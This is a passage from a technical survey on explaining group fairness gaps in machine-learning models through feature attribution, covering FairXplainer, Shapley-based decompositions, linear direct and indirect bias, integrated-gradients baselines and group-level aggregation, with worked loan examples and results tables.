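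Correcting the model lost little accuracy compared with training a fair network from scratch by the same method. With the demographic parity difference on Adult held to 0.01 or less, the corrected model was 82.99% accurate and the new network 83.15%. With the same limit on equalised odds instead, the new network made the same prediction for everyone and was 75.43% accurate, while the corrected model reached 83.53%.

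### Dividing the variance within each group

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, object that a gap between groups is a property of a whole dataset and that averages of local explanations may approximate it poorly. They also want separate values for the joint effects of features, which ordinary SHAP values spread among the individual features. Their method, FairXplainer, divides the gap in yes-or-no decisions with variance decomposition, which engineers use to trace variation in a model's output to its inputs.

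It first rewrites approval rates as variances. If a group's approval rate is p, the variance of its decisions is p(1 − p), so p equals the variance divided by 1 − p. The gap is therefore

p(A) − p(B) = Var(A)/(1 − p(A)) − Var(B)/(1 − p(B))

FairXplainer then divides each group's variance among the features. A single feature's part is the variance of the approval rate across that feature's values. A pair's part is the variance across combinations of the two features' values, minus the parts that each explains alone, and larger sets follow the same pattern. Writing V(A, S) and V(B, S) for the parts belonging to a set of features S, its influence on the gap is

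w(S) = V(A, S)/(1 − p(A)) − V(B, S)/(1 − p(B))

The influences of all possible sets of features add up to the gap. FairXplainer estimates these influences by fitting smooth curves to the model's decisions within each group. In the main experiments, Ghosh and colleagues included no sets larger than pairs, so the sums only approximate the gap.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrated the method with a decision tree that uses fitness and income, but not age, to decide who is eligible for health insurance. They then lowered the income that less fit applicants need from 0.69 to 0.55, on a scale of 0 to 1, which helped the elderly.

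| | Original tree | Adjusted tree |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, young | 0.695 | 0.707 |
| Approval rate, elderly | 0.165 | 0.706 |
| Gap | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| Influence of fitness | 0.355 | 0.322 |
| Influence of income | 0.098 | −0.388 |
| Influence of the two combined | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Sum of influences | 0.507 | 0.004 |

Ghosh and colleagues take the negative influence of income in the adjusted tree as confirming that changing the income threshold offset the effect of fitness. The positive influence of income in the original tree is harder to explain. The elderly in this example tend to have higher incomes, and a higher income never counts against an applicant in either tree. The difference in incomes should therefore narrow the gap in both trees, and a Shapley decomposition should give income a negative share in both.

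The value is positive because FairXplainer measures how much decisions vary with a feature inside each group, not how far apart the groups are on that feature. A variation on the loan example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose everyone in group A has an income of 60 and everyone in group B has 50. In both groups, applicants are split equally among 2, 3, 4 and 5 years of employment. The lender uses its original rule and approves scores above 1.45.

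| Years employed | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4, refused | 1.2, refused |
| 3 | 1.5, approved | 1.3, refused |
| 4 | 1.6, approved | 1.4, refused |
| 5 | 1.7, approved | 1.5, approved |

The approval rates are 75% and 25%, so the gap is 0.5. It comes entirely from income, since employment has the same distribution in both groups. Lundberg's method, applied to the decisions, gives income 0.5 and employment 0. FairXplainer's formula gives income 0 and employment 0.5, which would lead a developer to work on the wrong feature. Income does not vary within either group, so its influence is zero. The variance of the decisions is 0.1875 in each group, all of it due to employment, whose influence is therefore 0.1875/0.25 − 0.1875/0.75 = 0.5.

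By the same reasoning, the protected attribute always has zero influence on its own, even in a model that uses nothing else, because everyone in a group shares it. If a model approves all of one group and none of the other, every influence is zero. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this case and conclude that the protected attribute is then solely responsible. But the original loan example, with a cutoff of 1.5, has the same pattern of decisions, and its rule uses only income and years of employment.

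### Comparing the sums with the true gap

Nobody knows the correct shares for a real model, so Ghosh and colleagues judged the methods mainly by how close the sum of the shares was to the measured gap. On COMPAS, they trained a logistic regression to predict reoffending and compared white defendants with everyone else. The measured gap was 0.174. FairXplainer's influences added up to 0.145, of which 0.1 came from the number of prior offences and 0.031 from combinations of features. Sex and age each had little influence separately, but their influence as a pair was −0.077. The SHAP values added up to 0.416, including 0.191 for age and 0.189 for prior offences.

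They repeated the comparison on four datasets, with several kinds of model and different protected attributes. The table gives the median error in the sum for two kinds of model, with FairXplainer including pairs of features.

| Dataset | Logistic regression: SHAP | Logistic regression: FairXplainer | Decision tree: SHAP | Decision tree: FairXplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 2.018 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.079 |
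| German credit | 0.361 | Ran out of time | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 0.468 | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Adult | 2.751 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

The SHAP errors for logistic regression are too large to be ordinary estimation errors. The group differences in SHAP values add up to the gap in the output they explain, a property called completeness. If that output were a probability or a yes-or-no decision, the sum would lie between −1 and 1. The true gap lies between 0 and 1, so the error would be at most 2, but it is larger than 2 on two of the datasets.

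The most likely explanation is a mismatch of scales. SHAP software often explains a logistic regression's log-odds, which have no upper limit, while Ghosh and colleagues measured the gap in decisions. The results for decision trees fit this explanation. SHAP normally explains a tree's predicted probabilities, and its errors there are small and lower than FairXplainer's on all four datasets. Ghosh and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, which is inferred from the published numbers. If it is right, the 0.416 for COMPAS is the gap in log-odds and does not show that SHAP divided the gap badly.

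A small error in the sum is also weak evidence that the shares are right. In the variation on the loan example, FairXplainer's influences add up to exactly 0.5 even though it attributes the disparity to the wrong feature. On the Titanic data, for a neural network that predicted who survived, with sex as the protected attribute, the influences added up to 0.769, close to the true gap of 0.83. But one of the largest was −0.752, for the pair of sex and fare, which should be zero by FairXplainer's own definition. Everyone in a group has the same sex, so the pair explains nothing beyond what fare explains alone. Large errors in individual influences can evidently cancel in the sum.

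Ghosh and colleagues ran one test relevant to the individual shares. In logistic regressions for COMPAS and Adult, they set one feature's coefficient to zero and recorded the change in the gap. They correlated these changes with the attributions, starting with the two most influential features and extending to the top six. FairXplainer's single-feature influences correlated more strongly with the changes than the SHAP values did, especially for the top-ranked features. A correlation across so few features is unstable, and with two features from a single model it can only be 1 or −1.

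The intervention also complicates the comparison because it moves everyone's scores relative to a fixed cutoff. If the lender with a cutoff of 1.5 sets the income coefficient to zero, group A scores 0.5 and group B scores 0.3, so the lender refuses everyone and the gap in decisions falls from 1 to 0. The gap in scores falls from 0.4 to 0.2, a drop that exactly matches the SHAP share for income. The score gap always changes this way in a linear model if the SHAP calculation treats the features as independent. A poor match with the gap in decisions may therefore reflect only the shift in scores, which a lender would normally offset by adjusting the cutoff.

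### Contributions at different thresholds

An attribution of scores ignores the cutoff, so it can misdescribe the gap in decisions. Suppose group A has an income of 65 and 4 years of employment, and group B still has 50 and 3. The scores are again 1.7 and 1.3, and income contributes 0.3 to the score gap while employment contributes 0.1. Group A's income with group B's employment gives a score of 1.6, and group B's income with group A's employment gives 1.4. At each of the cutoffs below, the lender approves group A and refuses group B, so the gap in decisions is always 1.

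| Cutoff | What it takes for approval | Income | Years employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | Both of group A's values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Group A's income | 1 | 0 |
| 1.35 | Either of group A's values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, propose a Shapley-based method that shows how a fairness measure varies with the threshold and which features contribute most to it at each one. They demonstrate the method in three case studies and report that using it to select features substantially reduced unfair results. For an audit of decisions, the relevant contributions are those at the threshold the lender uses. A developer considering a different threshold needs to recalculate them.

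### Significance tests and other ways of sharing the gap

A difference between two groups in a sample may be due to chance, and so may a feature's share of it. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds significance tests for both. It uses Shapley values in two stages. The first stage treats the groups as players and divides a measure such as the true positive rate between them. With two groups, the difference between their Shapley values is the gap in the measure divided by a constant, so a fairness criterion holds exactly when the values are equal. The second stage divides each group's value among the features.

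They applied the method to Adult with a model that used only age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status. Among people with high incomes, the model correctly identified men more often than women. The difference between the groups' values was 0.482, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.407 to 0.557. Since the method divides true positive rates by 0.5, the rate for random guessing, the true positive rates themselves differed by about 24 percentage points.

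Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also tried other rules for sharing the total. One of them, the Equal Surplus value, gives each feature the amount it produces on its own and divides the remainder equally among all the features. It is much quicker to compute than the Shapley value when there are many features.

| Feature | Shapley share | Equal Surplus share |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 |
| Working hours | 0.281 | 0.218 |
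| Years of education | 0.067 | −0.152 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |
| Total | 0.482 | 0.481 |

Both rules divide the same gap for the same model, but one attributes almost twice as much of it to age as the other does. The tests found no significant contribution from education under either rule. These tests account for sampling error but not for the choice of rule. To make the conclusions less dependent on that choice, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues count a feature as contributing to the gap if at least three of five rules give a significant result. Age, working hours and marital status met this criterion.

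Marital status narrows this gap, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it widened the gap on the same dataset. The results are compatible because one concerns true positive rates and the other average predictions, and the models and sharing rules also differ. An auditor who finds that marital status drives the gender gap in Adult under one criterion therefore cannot assume that it does so under another.

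The second stage also shows what each feature does within each group. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues give the example of a feature that raises acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its role would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If a feature raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would instead help women. An analyst who keeps only the difference between the groups can't tell these two cases apart.

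After Amri-Jouidel and colleagues adjusted the model's decisions to satisfy equalised odds, the difference between the groups fell to 0.047, and no feature's contribution differed significantly between men and women.

### Direct and indirect disparity in linear models

For linear models, an analyst can calculate separately how much of a disparity comes from the protected attribute's own coefficient and how much from the other features. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, do this for a score of the form

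score = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ + γS + constant

where S is a number that codes the protected attribute. "Direct" refers here to the coefficient γ, not to a causal effect. They measure the disparity as the variance of the groups' average scores plus the variance of the groups' standard deviations, and divide it into four parts:

- The direct part, γ² Var(S), comes from the protected attribute's own coefficient.
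- The indirect mean part is the variance of the groups' average scores without the γS term.
- The interaction part is positive when the direct and indirect effects favour the same group and negative when they favour different groups.
- The structural part is the variance of the groups' standard deviations.

With two groups of equal size, the variance of their average scores is the square of half the gap. In the original loan example this is 0.2² = 0.04, all of it indirect. If the lender adds a direct bonus of 0.2 for group A, the gap grows to 0.6 and the variance to 0.09, made up of 0.01 direct, 0.04 indirect and 0.04 interaction. The interaction appears only because the measure squares the gap. The gap itself is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, 0.2 + 0.4.

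When two groups have the same average score, their approval rates can still differ, because a high cutoff favours the group whose scores are more widely spread. The structural part captures this effect. Lundberg's method applied to the scores would have no gap to attribute to features, because the averages are equal.

Tierny and colleagues tested linear models on three datasets, with and without the protected attribute. They measured disparity as the largest demographic parity difference between two groups that any cutoff on the scores could produce. The last column gives results for a model they adjusted to equalise the groups' averages and spreads.

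| Prediction task | With protected attribute | Without it | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades, by race | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Violent crime in US communities, by share of Black residents | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| A vital sign of intensive-care patients, by ethnicity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Leaving out the protected attribute removed most of the disparity for the law students but very little in the other two cases, where the remaining features accounted for almost all of it. The adjustment worked in all three cases, although on the crime data the average share of variance explained within groups fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

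Tierny and colleagues offer an approximate formula for dividing the indirect disparity among individual features that do not correlate within groups. For each feature, it sums three terms, which cover the difference in group averages, the difference in spread and the interaction with γ. But it can leave out a large part of the total. In the original loan example, if the scores vary equally within both groups, the formula gives income 0.1² = 0.01 and employment 0.01, while the indirect disparity is 0.04. The missing 0.02 arises because the measure squares the gap, which adds a term for the product of the two features' effects. This term is positive because both features favour group A. With two groups, such a term exists for every pair of features that affect the score and have different group averages, even if the features do not correlate within groups. Lundberg's group differences need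 no such term because they divide the gap itself, 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

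## Applying integrated gradients to individuals and choosing the baseline

Auditors may want to see how each feature affected particular applicants, as well as how much it contributed to the overall gap. Integrated gradients (IG) can provide this for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. It gives each person a set of attributions, which the auditor can compare across groups. The attributions depend on the baseline, and some baselines that are reasonable for explaining one person's score are unsuitable for explaining a gap.

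### Computing the attributions

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the predicted probability of approval.
2. Choose the baseline x′.
3. Pick m evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to the person's features x.
4. Calculate each feature's gradient at every point, average it over the points and multiply by the feature's distance from its baseline value.
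5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are too far apart, increase m.

The output being explained has to stay the same along the whole path. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, explains the class predicted for each person and holds that class fixed so that completeness applies. Comparing groups also requires explaining the same output for everyone. If approved applicants get attributions for approval and refused applicants get attributions for refusal, the signs for refused applicants are reversed and the group averages mean little.

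The auditor also has to choose whether to explain a classifier's probabilities or its logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, recommends logits because the conversion flattens out at the extremes. Flat stretches can distort the result. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that the parts of the path where an image classifier's output barely changes contribute disproportionately to the attributions. Completeness does not prevent this, because large positive and negative contributions can cancel in the total. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), which builds a training penalty on IG, also uses logits. However, attributions computed on logits divide a gap in logits, not in probabilities.

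To see the steps at work, take the model F = x₁·x₂ and a person with the features (2, 2). The baseline is (0, 0). The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, and vice versa. With m = 4, the calculation is:

| Point on the path | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.25 |
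| Average × distance of 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The attributions add up to 5, but the output rises only from 0 to 4. The total is too high because each point lies at the far end of its quarter of the path, where the gradient is largest. With 20 points the total falls to 4.2, and with 100 to 4.04. Placing the four points in the middle of their quarters gives the exact attributions, 2 and 2, because these gradients change at a constant rate.

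Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. The check in step 5 detects numerical errors but not a poor baseline, because exact attributions satisfy completeness for any baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more general limits on what such attributions can reveal about a model.

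### How the baseline changes the division of a gap

Suppose everyone in group A has the features (x₁, x₂) = (2, 2) and everyone in group B has (1, 2). The model F = x₁·x₂ gives them scores of 4 and 2, so the gap is 2. The groups differ only in x₁.

If the auditor uses one baseline x′ for everyone, F(x′) cancels in the comparison between groups, just as φ₀ does for SHAP values, so the difference in total attribution always equals the score gap. The division between the features can still change:

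| Baseline | Attributions in group A (x₁, x₂) | Attributions in group B (x₁, x₂) | Difference (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Group B's profile: (1, 2) | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

IG attributes half of the gap to x₂ when the baseline is zero, even though the groups do not differ on x₂. It attributes the whole gap to x₁ when the baseline is group B's profile.

Both calculations are correct. With the zero baseline, the attributions explain why each score is above 0. Moving x₂ from 0 to 2 raises the score more in group A, where x₁ is higher, so x₂ gets more credit there. But x₂ is already equal across the groups, so a developer who read this as a reason to equalise it would have nothing to change.

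For any common baseline (a, b), IG gives x₁ a share of (2 + b)/2 and x₂ a share of (2 − b)/2. With b = 1, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5. With b = 4, they are 3 and −1, so x₂ appears to narrow the gap. The share of x₂ is zero only when b = 2, the value of x₂ in both groups. Shapley values would not help, because for a product of two features they give the same shares as IG from the same baseline. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) discusses common situations in tabular data where the two methods agree and others where they do not.

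The common baseline doesn't affect how the gap is divided between features when the model adds up a separate effect for each one. If F = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), the attribution of x₁ is g₁(x₁) − g₁(x₁′), and the baseline term cancels when the groups are compared. The original loan rule has this form, so income and employment each get 0.2 of the 0.4 gap from any common baseline. A logistic regression without interaction terms has this form in log-odds but not in probabilities, so an auditor has to choose the baseline more carefully when explaining its probabilities than when explaining its log-odds.

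The total can also go wrong if the groups have different baselines, x′(A) and x′(B). The difference in total attribution is then

score gap − (F(x′(A)) − F(x′(B)))

In the loan example, suppose the auditor uses each group's own average as its baseline. Everyone matches their group's average, so every attribution is zero. The gap of 0.4 is now entirely the difference between the baselines' scores, 1.7 and 1.3. If incomes and years of employment varied within the groups, individual applicants would have nonzero attributions, but under the linear rule these would still average to zero in each group.

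A baseline taken from a person's own group can help explain why that person's prediction differs from the group's benchmark. Hentschel gives the example of asking why a newborn girl's predicted adult height differs from the benchmark for girls. A lender could similarly ask why one applicant in group B scores lower than others in that group. The answer may help that applicant, but it cannot explain why group B as a whole scores lower than group A.

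### Comparing common baselines

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit baseline makes clear what question is being asked. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for a model that recognises objects. A loan application has no obvious equivalent, because an income of zero and no years of employment describe a real kind of applicant rather than missing information.

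Zero can also mean different things depending on how the developer prepared the data. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, point out that if a categorical feature is coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is one of the categories. Developers commonly rescale numerical features for neural networks to have an average of zero, and zero is then the average applicant's value. An audit that reports a zero baseline therefore has to report the scaling as well.

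On images, the choice of baseline has a large measured effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored IG on how well it identified the parts of 500 images that mattered to a classifier. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with a zero image to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. The score with an average image was 0.272.

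An average of the data has two weaknesses as a baseline. First, it may not describe a possible person. The average applicant might be 48% female and have 1.4 children. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a similar problem in physical systems with many variables, where the average state may never occur. Second, the output for the average person can differ from the average output. Hentschel illustrates this with the model F = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The output at the mean is 1, but the average output is 2, so the attributions explain how far each person's output is from 1 rather than from 2. In this model the discrepancy is the same for everyone, so it would cancel in a comparison between groups. When features interact, the baseline can also change how the gap between groups is divided among the features.

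Random noise is another possible baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used IG with a zero signal and with noise that matched the training data's mean and variance. The zero signal represents no activity, while the noise keeps the general statistical properties of a recording but disrupts its patterns over time. For tabular data, drawing each feature separately in this way can produce combinations of values that no applicant has.

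Another kind of noise baseline adds random variation to each person's own values. It is unsuitable for explaining a gap because the baselines differ between the groups just as the people do. In the loan example, group A's baselines would average an income of 60 and 5 years of employment, and group B's would average 50 and 3, so the average attributions would be zero in both groups.

Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues proposed in 2021, averages IG over many baselines drawn from the data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this reduces dependence on any one baseline and makes the attributions more stable. A person's attributions then add up to the model's output for that person minus its average output, so the mismatch in Hentschel's example disappears. In the product example, every baseline drawn from the two groups has x₂ = 2, so expected gradients attributes the whole gap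 to x₁.

Expected gradients takes more computation because the auditor has to repeat the calculation for each baseline, and a small random sample of baselines adds noise. Hentschel proposes using only people with outputs close to the average as baselines, weighted so that their average output exactly matches the reference group's. In the example above, attributions from a single random baseline had 3.83 times as much variance under expected gradients as under this alternative. Averaged over everyone, expected gradients attributed zero to both x₁ and x₂, while Hentschel's method attributed 0.44 to x₁ and −0.44 to x₂. Hentschel treats this difference as a bias in expected gradients, but it is a bias only if the auditor is asking why a prediction differs from a neutral one.

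To explain a gap, it is more direct to ask why group A's scores differ from group B's. Hentschel's framework allows for this, since it suggests accepted applications as the reference for explaining a rejection. An auditor can likewise pair each member of group A with baselines drawn from group B. Each pair's attributions add up to the difference between the two people's scores, so their averages over all pairs add up exactly to the gap. Both ends of each integration path are real people, and swapping the groups only reverses the signs of the attributions.

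Haug and colleagues compared baselines on five tabular datasets, including COMPAS, using IG and three other attribution methods. They replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measured how much the model's predictive performance fell. No baseline was best in every case. A constant, a blurred copy of each person's values, noise around those values and a sample of the training data all did well on average. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, and the person in the dataset furthest from the one being explained, often did little or no better than a random benchmark. Haug and colleagues suggest that these two baselines may be outliers or lie outside the data.

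A baseline that does well on this test can still fail on a gap, as the loan example shows:

| Baseline | Income | Years employed | Total (true gap: 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any common baseline | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average of the applicant's own group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant's own values plus noise, averaged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most distant applicant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The value in the last row is twice the true gap because the most distant applicant always belongs to the other group. IG counts the difference once as an advantage for group A and again as a disadvantage for group B.

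### Categories and impossible people

The straight line from the baseline to a person's features can pass through feature values that no person could have. If a model codes job types as 0 to 3, the path from type 0 to type 3 passes through types 1 and 2, although the numbering is arbitrary. Giving each category its own yes-or-no input avoids the false ordering, and the auditor can add up the attributions of these inputs. But the path still passes through fractions of a category, and an all-zero baseline describes someone who belongs to no category.

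Training data contain no such people, so the data don't determine the scores the model gives them, but IG can depend on those scores. Suppose s is 1 for men and 0 for women, m is 1 for married people and 0 for everyone else, and a model gives a score of 1 to married men and 0 to everyone else. Many formulas produce these scores. The table shows the attributions for a married man, with an unmarried woman as the baseline.

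| Formula | Score for married men | Score for everyone else | Attribution to sex | Attribution to marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s · m | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s⁹ · m | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| s · m⁹ | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All three models give the same output as one another for every real person, yet the share attributed to sex ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance guarantees equal attributions only for models that agree on all possible inputs. These three disagree on inputs with fractional values for sex and marital status, so their different attributions do not contradict it.

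Marginal Shapley values from the same baseline give one half to each feature in all three models because they use only whole values of s and m. But they too can rely on unrealistic combinations of features. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives to IG's straight line, including adaptive paths and paths defined by a generative model. These may stay closer to realistic data, but any continuous path from one category to another passes through values in between.

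### Hard decisions

IG works less well for yes-or-no decisions. If a lender approves scores above 1.5, a small change in income leaves the decision unchanged for almost every applicant, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where it is undefined. An auditor who follows the five steps from a refused applicant to an approved one will usually get attributions of zero even though the decision changes from 0 to 1, and using more points does not help. Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness only for functions without such jumps.

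Decision trees cause the same difficulty because their outputs are constant over whole ranges of inputs. Hentschel cites separate work that computes exact IG for trees by treating each jump as a concentrated gradient. Another workaround is to replace the cutoff c with a steep curve, such as

decision ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−1000 × (score − c)))

The steepness makes the number of points important. In the version of the loan example where group A has an income of 65 and 4 years of employment and group B has 50 and 3, the scores are 1.7 and 1.3. Group B's profile is the baseline. With 20 points and a cutoff of 1.65, the attributions add up to about 0.002, because no point lies close enough to the cutoff. Moving the cutoff to 1.5 raises the total to about 5, because one point then lies exactly on it. With 2,000 points, both totals are about 1, which is the correct value.

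Even then, the IG shares do not reflect the role of the cutoff. IG divides the decision gap in the same proportions as the score gap at both cutoffs, with 0.75 for income and 0.25 for employment. The Shapley shares change from 1 for income and 0 for employment at a cutoff of 1.5 to one half each at 1.65. Fiddler AI's *Integrated Gradients vs SHAP* notes that Shapley-based methods can handle both discrete and continuous outputs, but that the computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features.

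### Using the opposite sex as the baseline

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, used IG to find out whether a model's group disparity came from its direct use of sex or from other features. In federated learning, several parties train one model together without sharing their data. Here, the parties were the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 census records for training and 2,000 for testing. The model was a small neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and sex was one of its inputs.

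Chang and Shokri set the baseline for sex to the opposite value, so a woman's baseline was male and a man's was female. For the other features, they used the average over the test data. They examined the party whose model, when trained on its own data alone, had the largest disparity. Sex had the largest attribution of any feature, positive on average for men and negative for women, while the attributions of the other features were similar for the two sexes. They concluded that direct use of sex was the main cause of the disparity.

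Chang and Shokri then tested this by changing the model. In the federated model, the demographic parity difference between men and women was 0.217. When they multiplied the 104 parameters associated with sex by 0.1, the difference fell to 0.067 and accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the difference to 0.78. Changing other parameters in the same layer had little effect. This test is better evidence than the attributions alone because it measures how the disparity changes when the model relies less on sex.

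The attributions exaggerate the role of sex. In the loan example with a direct bonus of 0.2 for group A, the gap is 0.6. The table compares two baselines for this example. Both set income and employment to the average of all applicants. For group membership, one uses the average and the other uses the opposite group.

| Baseline for group membership | Income | Years employed | Group membership | Total (true gap: 0.6) |
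|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Opposite group | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The opposite-group baseline counts the bonus twice, as a gain for group A and as a loss for group B, so group membership looks twice as important as income, although each contributes 0.2. Chang and Shokri's comparison overstates the importance of sex relative to the other features in the same way. Their model also had 54 inputs after encoding, so differences in the other inputs that are too small to notice individually could still add up to a meaningful part of the gap.

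To measure only the direct use of sex, an auditor can change a person's sex and keep their other features the same. By completeness, the attribution of sex then equals the change in score, which the auditor can get without gradients by running the model twice. Chang and Shokri's baseline uses average values for the other features, so all the features change together along the path, and the attribution of sex also depends on how sex interacts with them. A protected attribute has an opposite value only if it has two values. Race had nine categories in the data, so Chang and Shokri's method uses the average for race, which is a mixture of categories that doesn't describe any person.

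No version of this baseline can identify proxies, because sex can have an attribution of zero in a model that relies on them. If a lender leaves sex out of the model, sex has no attribution to examine. Chang and Shokri leave this case to future work.

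## Aggregating individual attributions by group

An auditor who has attributions for individual applicants still has to combine them into a finding about groups. There are four main ways to do this:

- The signed mean averages a feature's attributions within each group and keeps the plus and minus signs.
- The mean absolute value drops the signs before averaging.
- A comparison of distributions checks whether the two groups' attributions follow the same pattern, not just whether they have the same average.
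- A subgroup search looks for combinations of protected attributes, such as young women, for which a feature's attributions are unusual.

### What signed and absolute means hide

In the loan example, with the average of all applicants as the baseline, the groups' signed means differ by 0.2 for each feature, and these differences add up to the gap of 0.4. The absolute means, however, are the same in both groups, at 0.1.

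*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes the mean absolute value and the mean squared value as the two most common ways to summarise SHAP values over a dataset. Both discard the signs, so they measure how strongly a model relies on a feature but not whom the feature helps.

Signed means also miss some things. The applicants in the table differ from those in the loan example, but the lender's rule, average income (55) and average employment (4 years) are the same.

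| Case | Group A (income, years) | Group B (income, years) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60, 5 | 50, 3 |
| Opposing features | 60, 3 | 50, 5 |
| Unequal spread | Half 70, 4 and half 40, 4 | 55, 4 |
| Different combinations | Half 60, 5 and half 50, 3 | Half 60, 3 and half 50, 5 |

The next table subtracts group B's means from group A's.

| Case | Gap in average scores | Signed means (income, years) | Absolute means (income, years) |
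|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Opposing features | 0 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Unequal spread | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0 |
| Different combinations | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With opposing features, everyone scores 1.5. Income favours group A and employment favours group B by the same amount, so the two cancel in the total. An auditor can see this only by looking at the features separately. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, a 2026 paper on medical images, measures such masking with a "cancellation ratio".

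With unequal spread, positive and negative attributions cancel between people. Half of group A gets +0.3 for income and the other half gets −0.3, while everyone in group B gets zero. Group A's scores are 1.8 and 1.2, and group B's are all 1.5. The lender approves half of group A and none of group B at a cutoff of 1.6, but half of group A and all of group B at 1.4. We can tell from the absolute means that income matters more in group A, but not which group benefits, since that depends on the cutoff.

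In the last case, neither kind of mean shows a difference. Each feature gets +0.1 for half of each group and −0.1 for the other half. But in group A the two attributions always have the same sign, which produces scores of 1.7 and 1.3, while in group B they always have opposite signs, so everyone scores 1.5. The approval rates again differ by 50 percentage points at a cutoff of 1.6. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show that groups can have the same distribution of attributions for each feature and still have different scores.

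### Attributions to sex in three census datasets

Papanikou and colleagues tested aggregation by group on the Adult dataset and on 2023 census data covering 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. They trained random forests to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000 and explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and DiCE. DiCE produces counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to a person's features that would reverse the prediction.

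For each group and type of outcome, they explained predictions for 100 people in Adult and California and 50 in Louisiana. With LIME and SHAP, they used people with positive predictions to examine demographic parity, true positives for equal opportunity, and both true and false positives for equalised odds. With DiCE, they used people with negative predictions to find what would have made those predictions positive.

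The table shows their results for sex. The attributions are signed means for people with positive predictions, and every difference is men minus women.

| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| Difference in LIME attribution to sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Difference in SHAP attribution to sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| Gap after deleting sex and retraining | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
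| Reduction in the gap | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.127 |

Both methods indicate that sex favoured men in all three datasets, but on Adult the LIME figure, 0.132, is more than nine times the SHAP figure. LIME's attributions do not have to add up to the prediction, so 0.132 is not a share of the gap of 0.165, though an auditor might conclude from it that sex accounts for most of the gap. Deleting sex reduced the gap by only 0.013.

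Across the three datasets, the SHAP differences follow the same order as the reductions in the gap, but the LIME differences do not. Three datasets are too few to establish that SHAP predicts the effect of deletion. In California and Louisiana, the SHAP difference was also at least 1.5 times the reduction.

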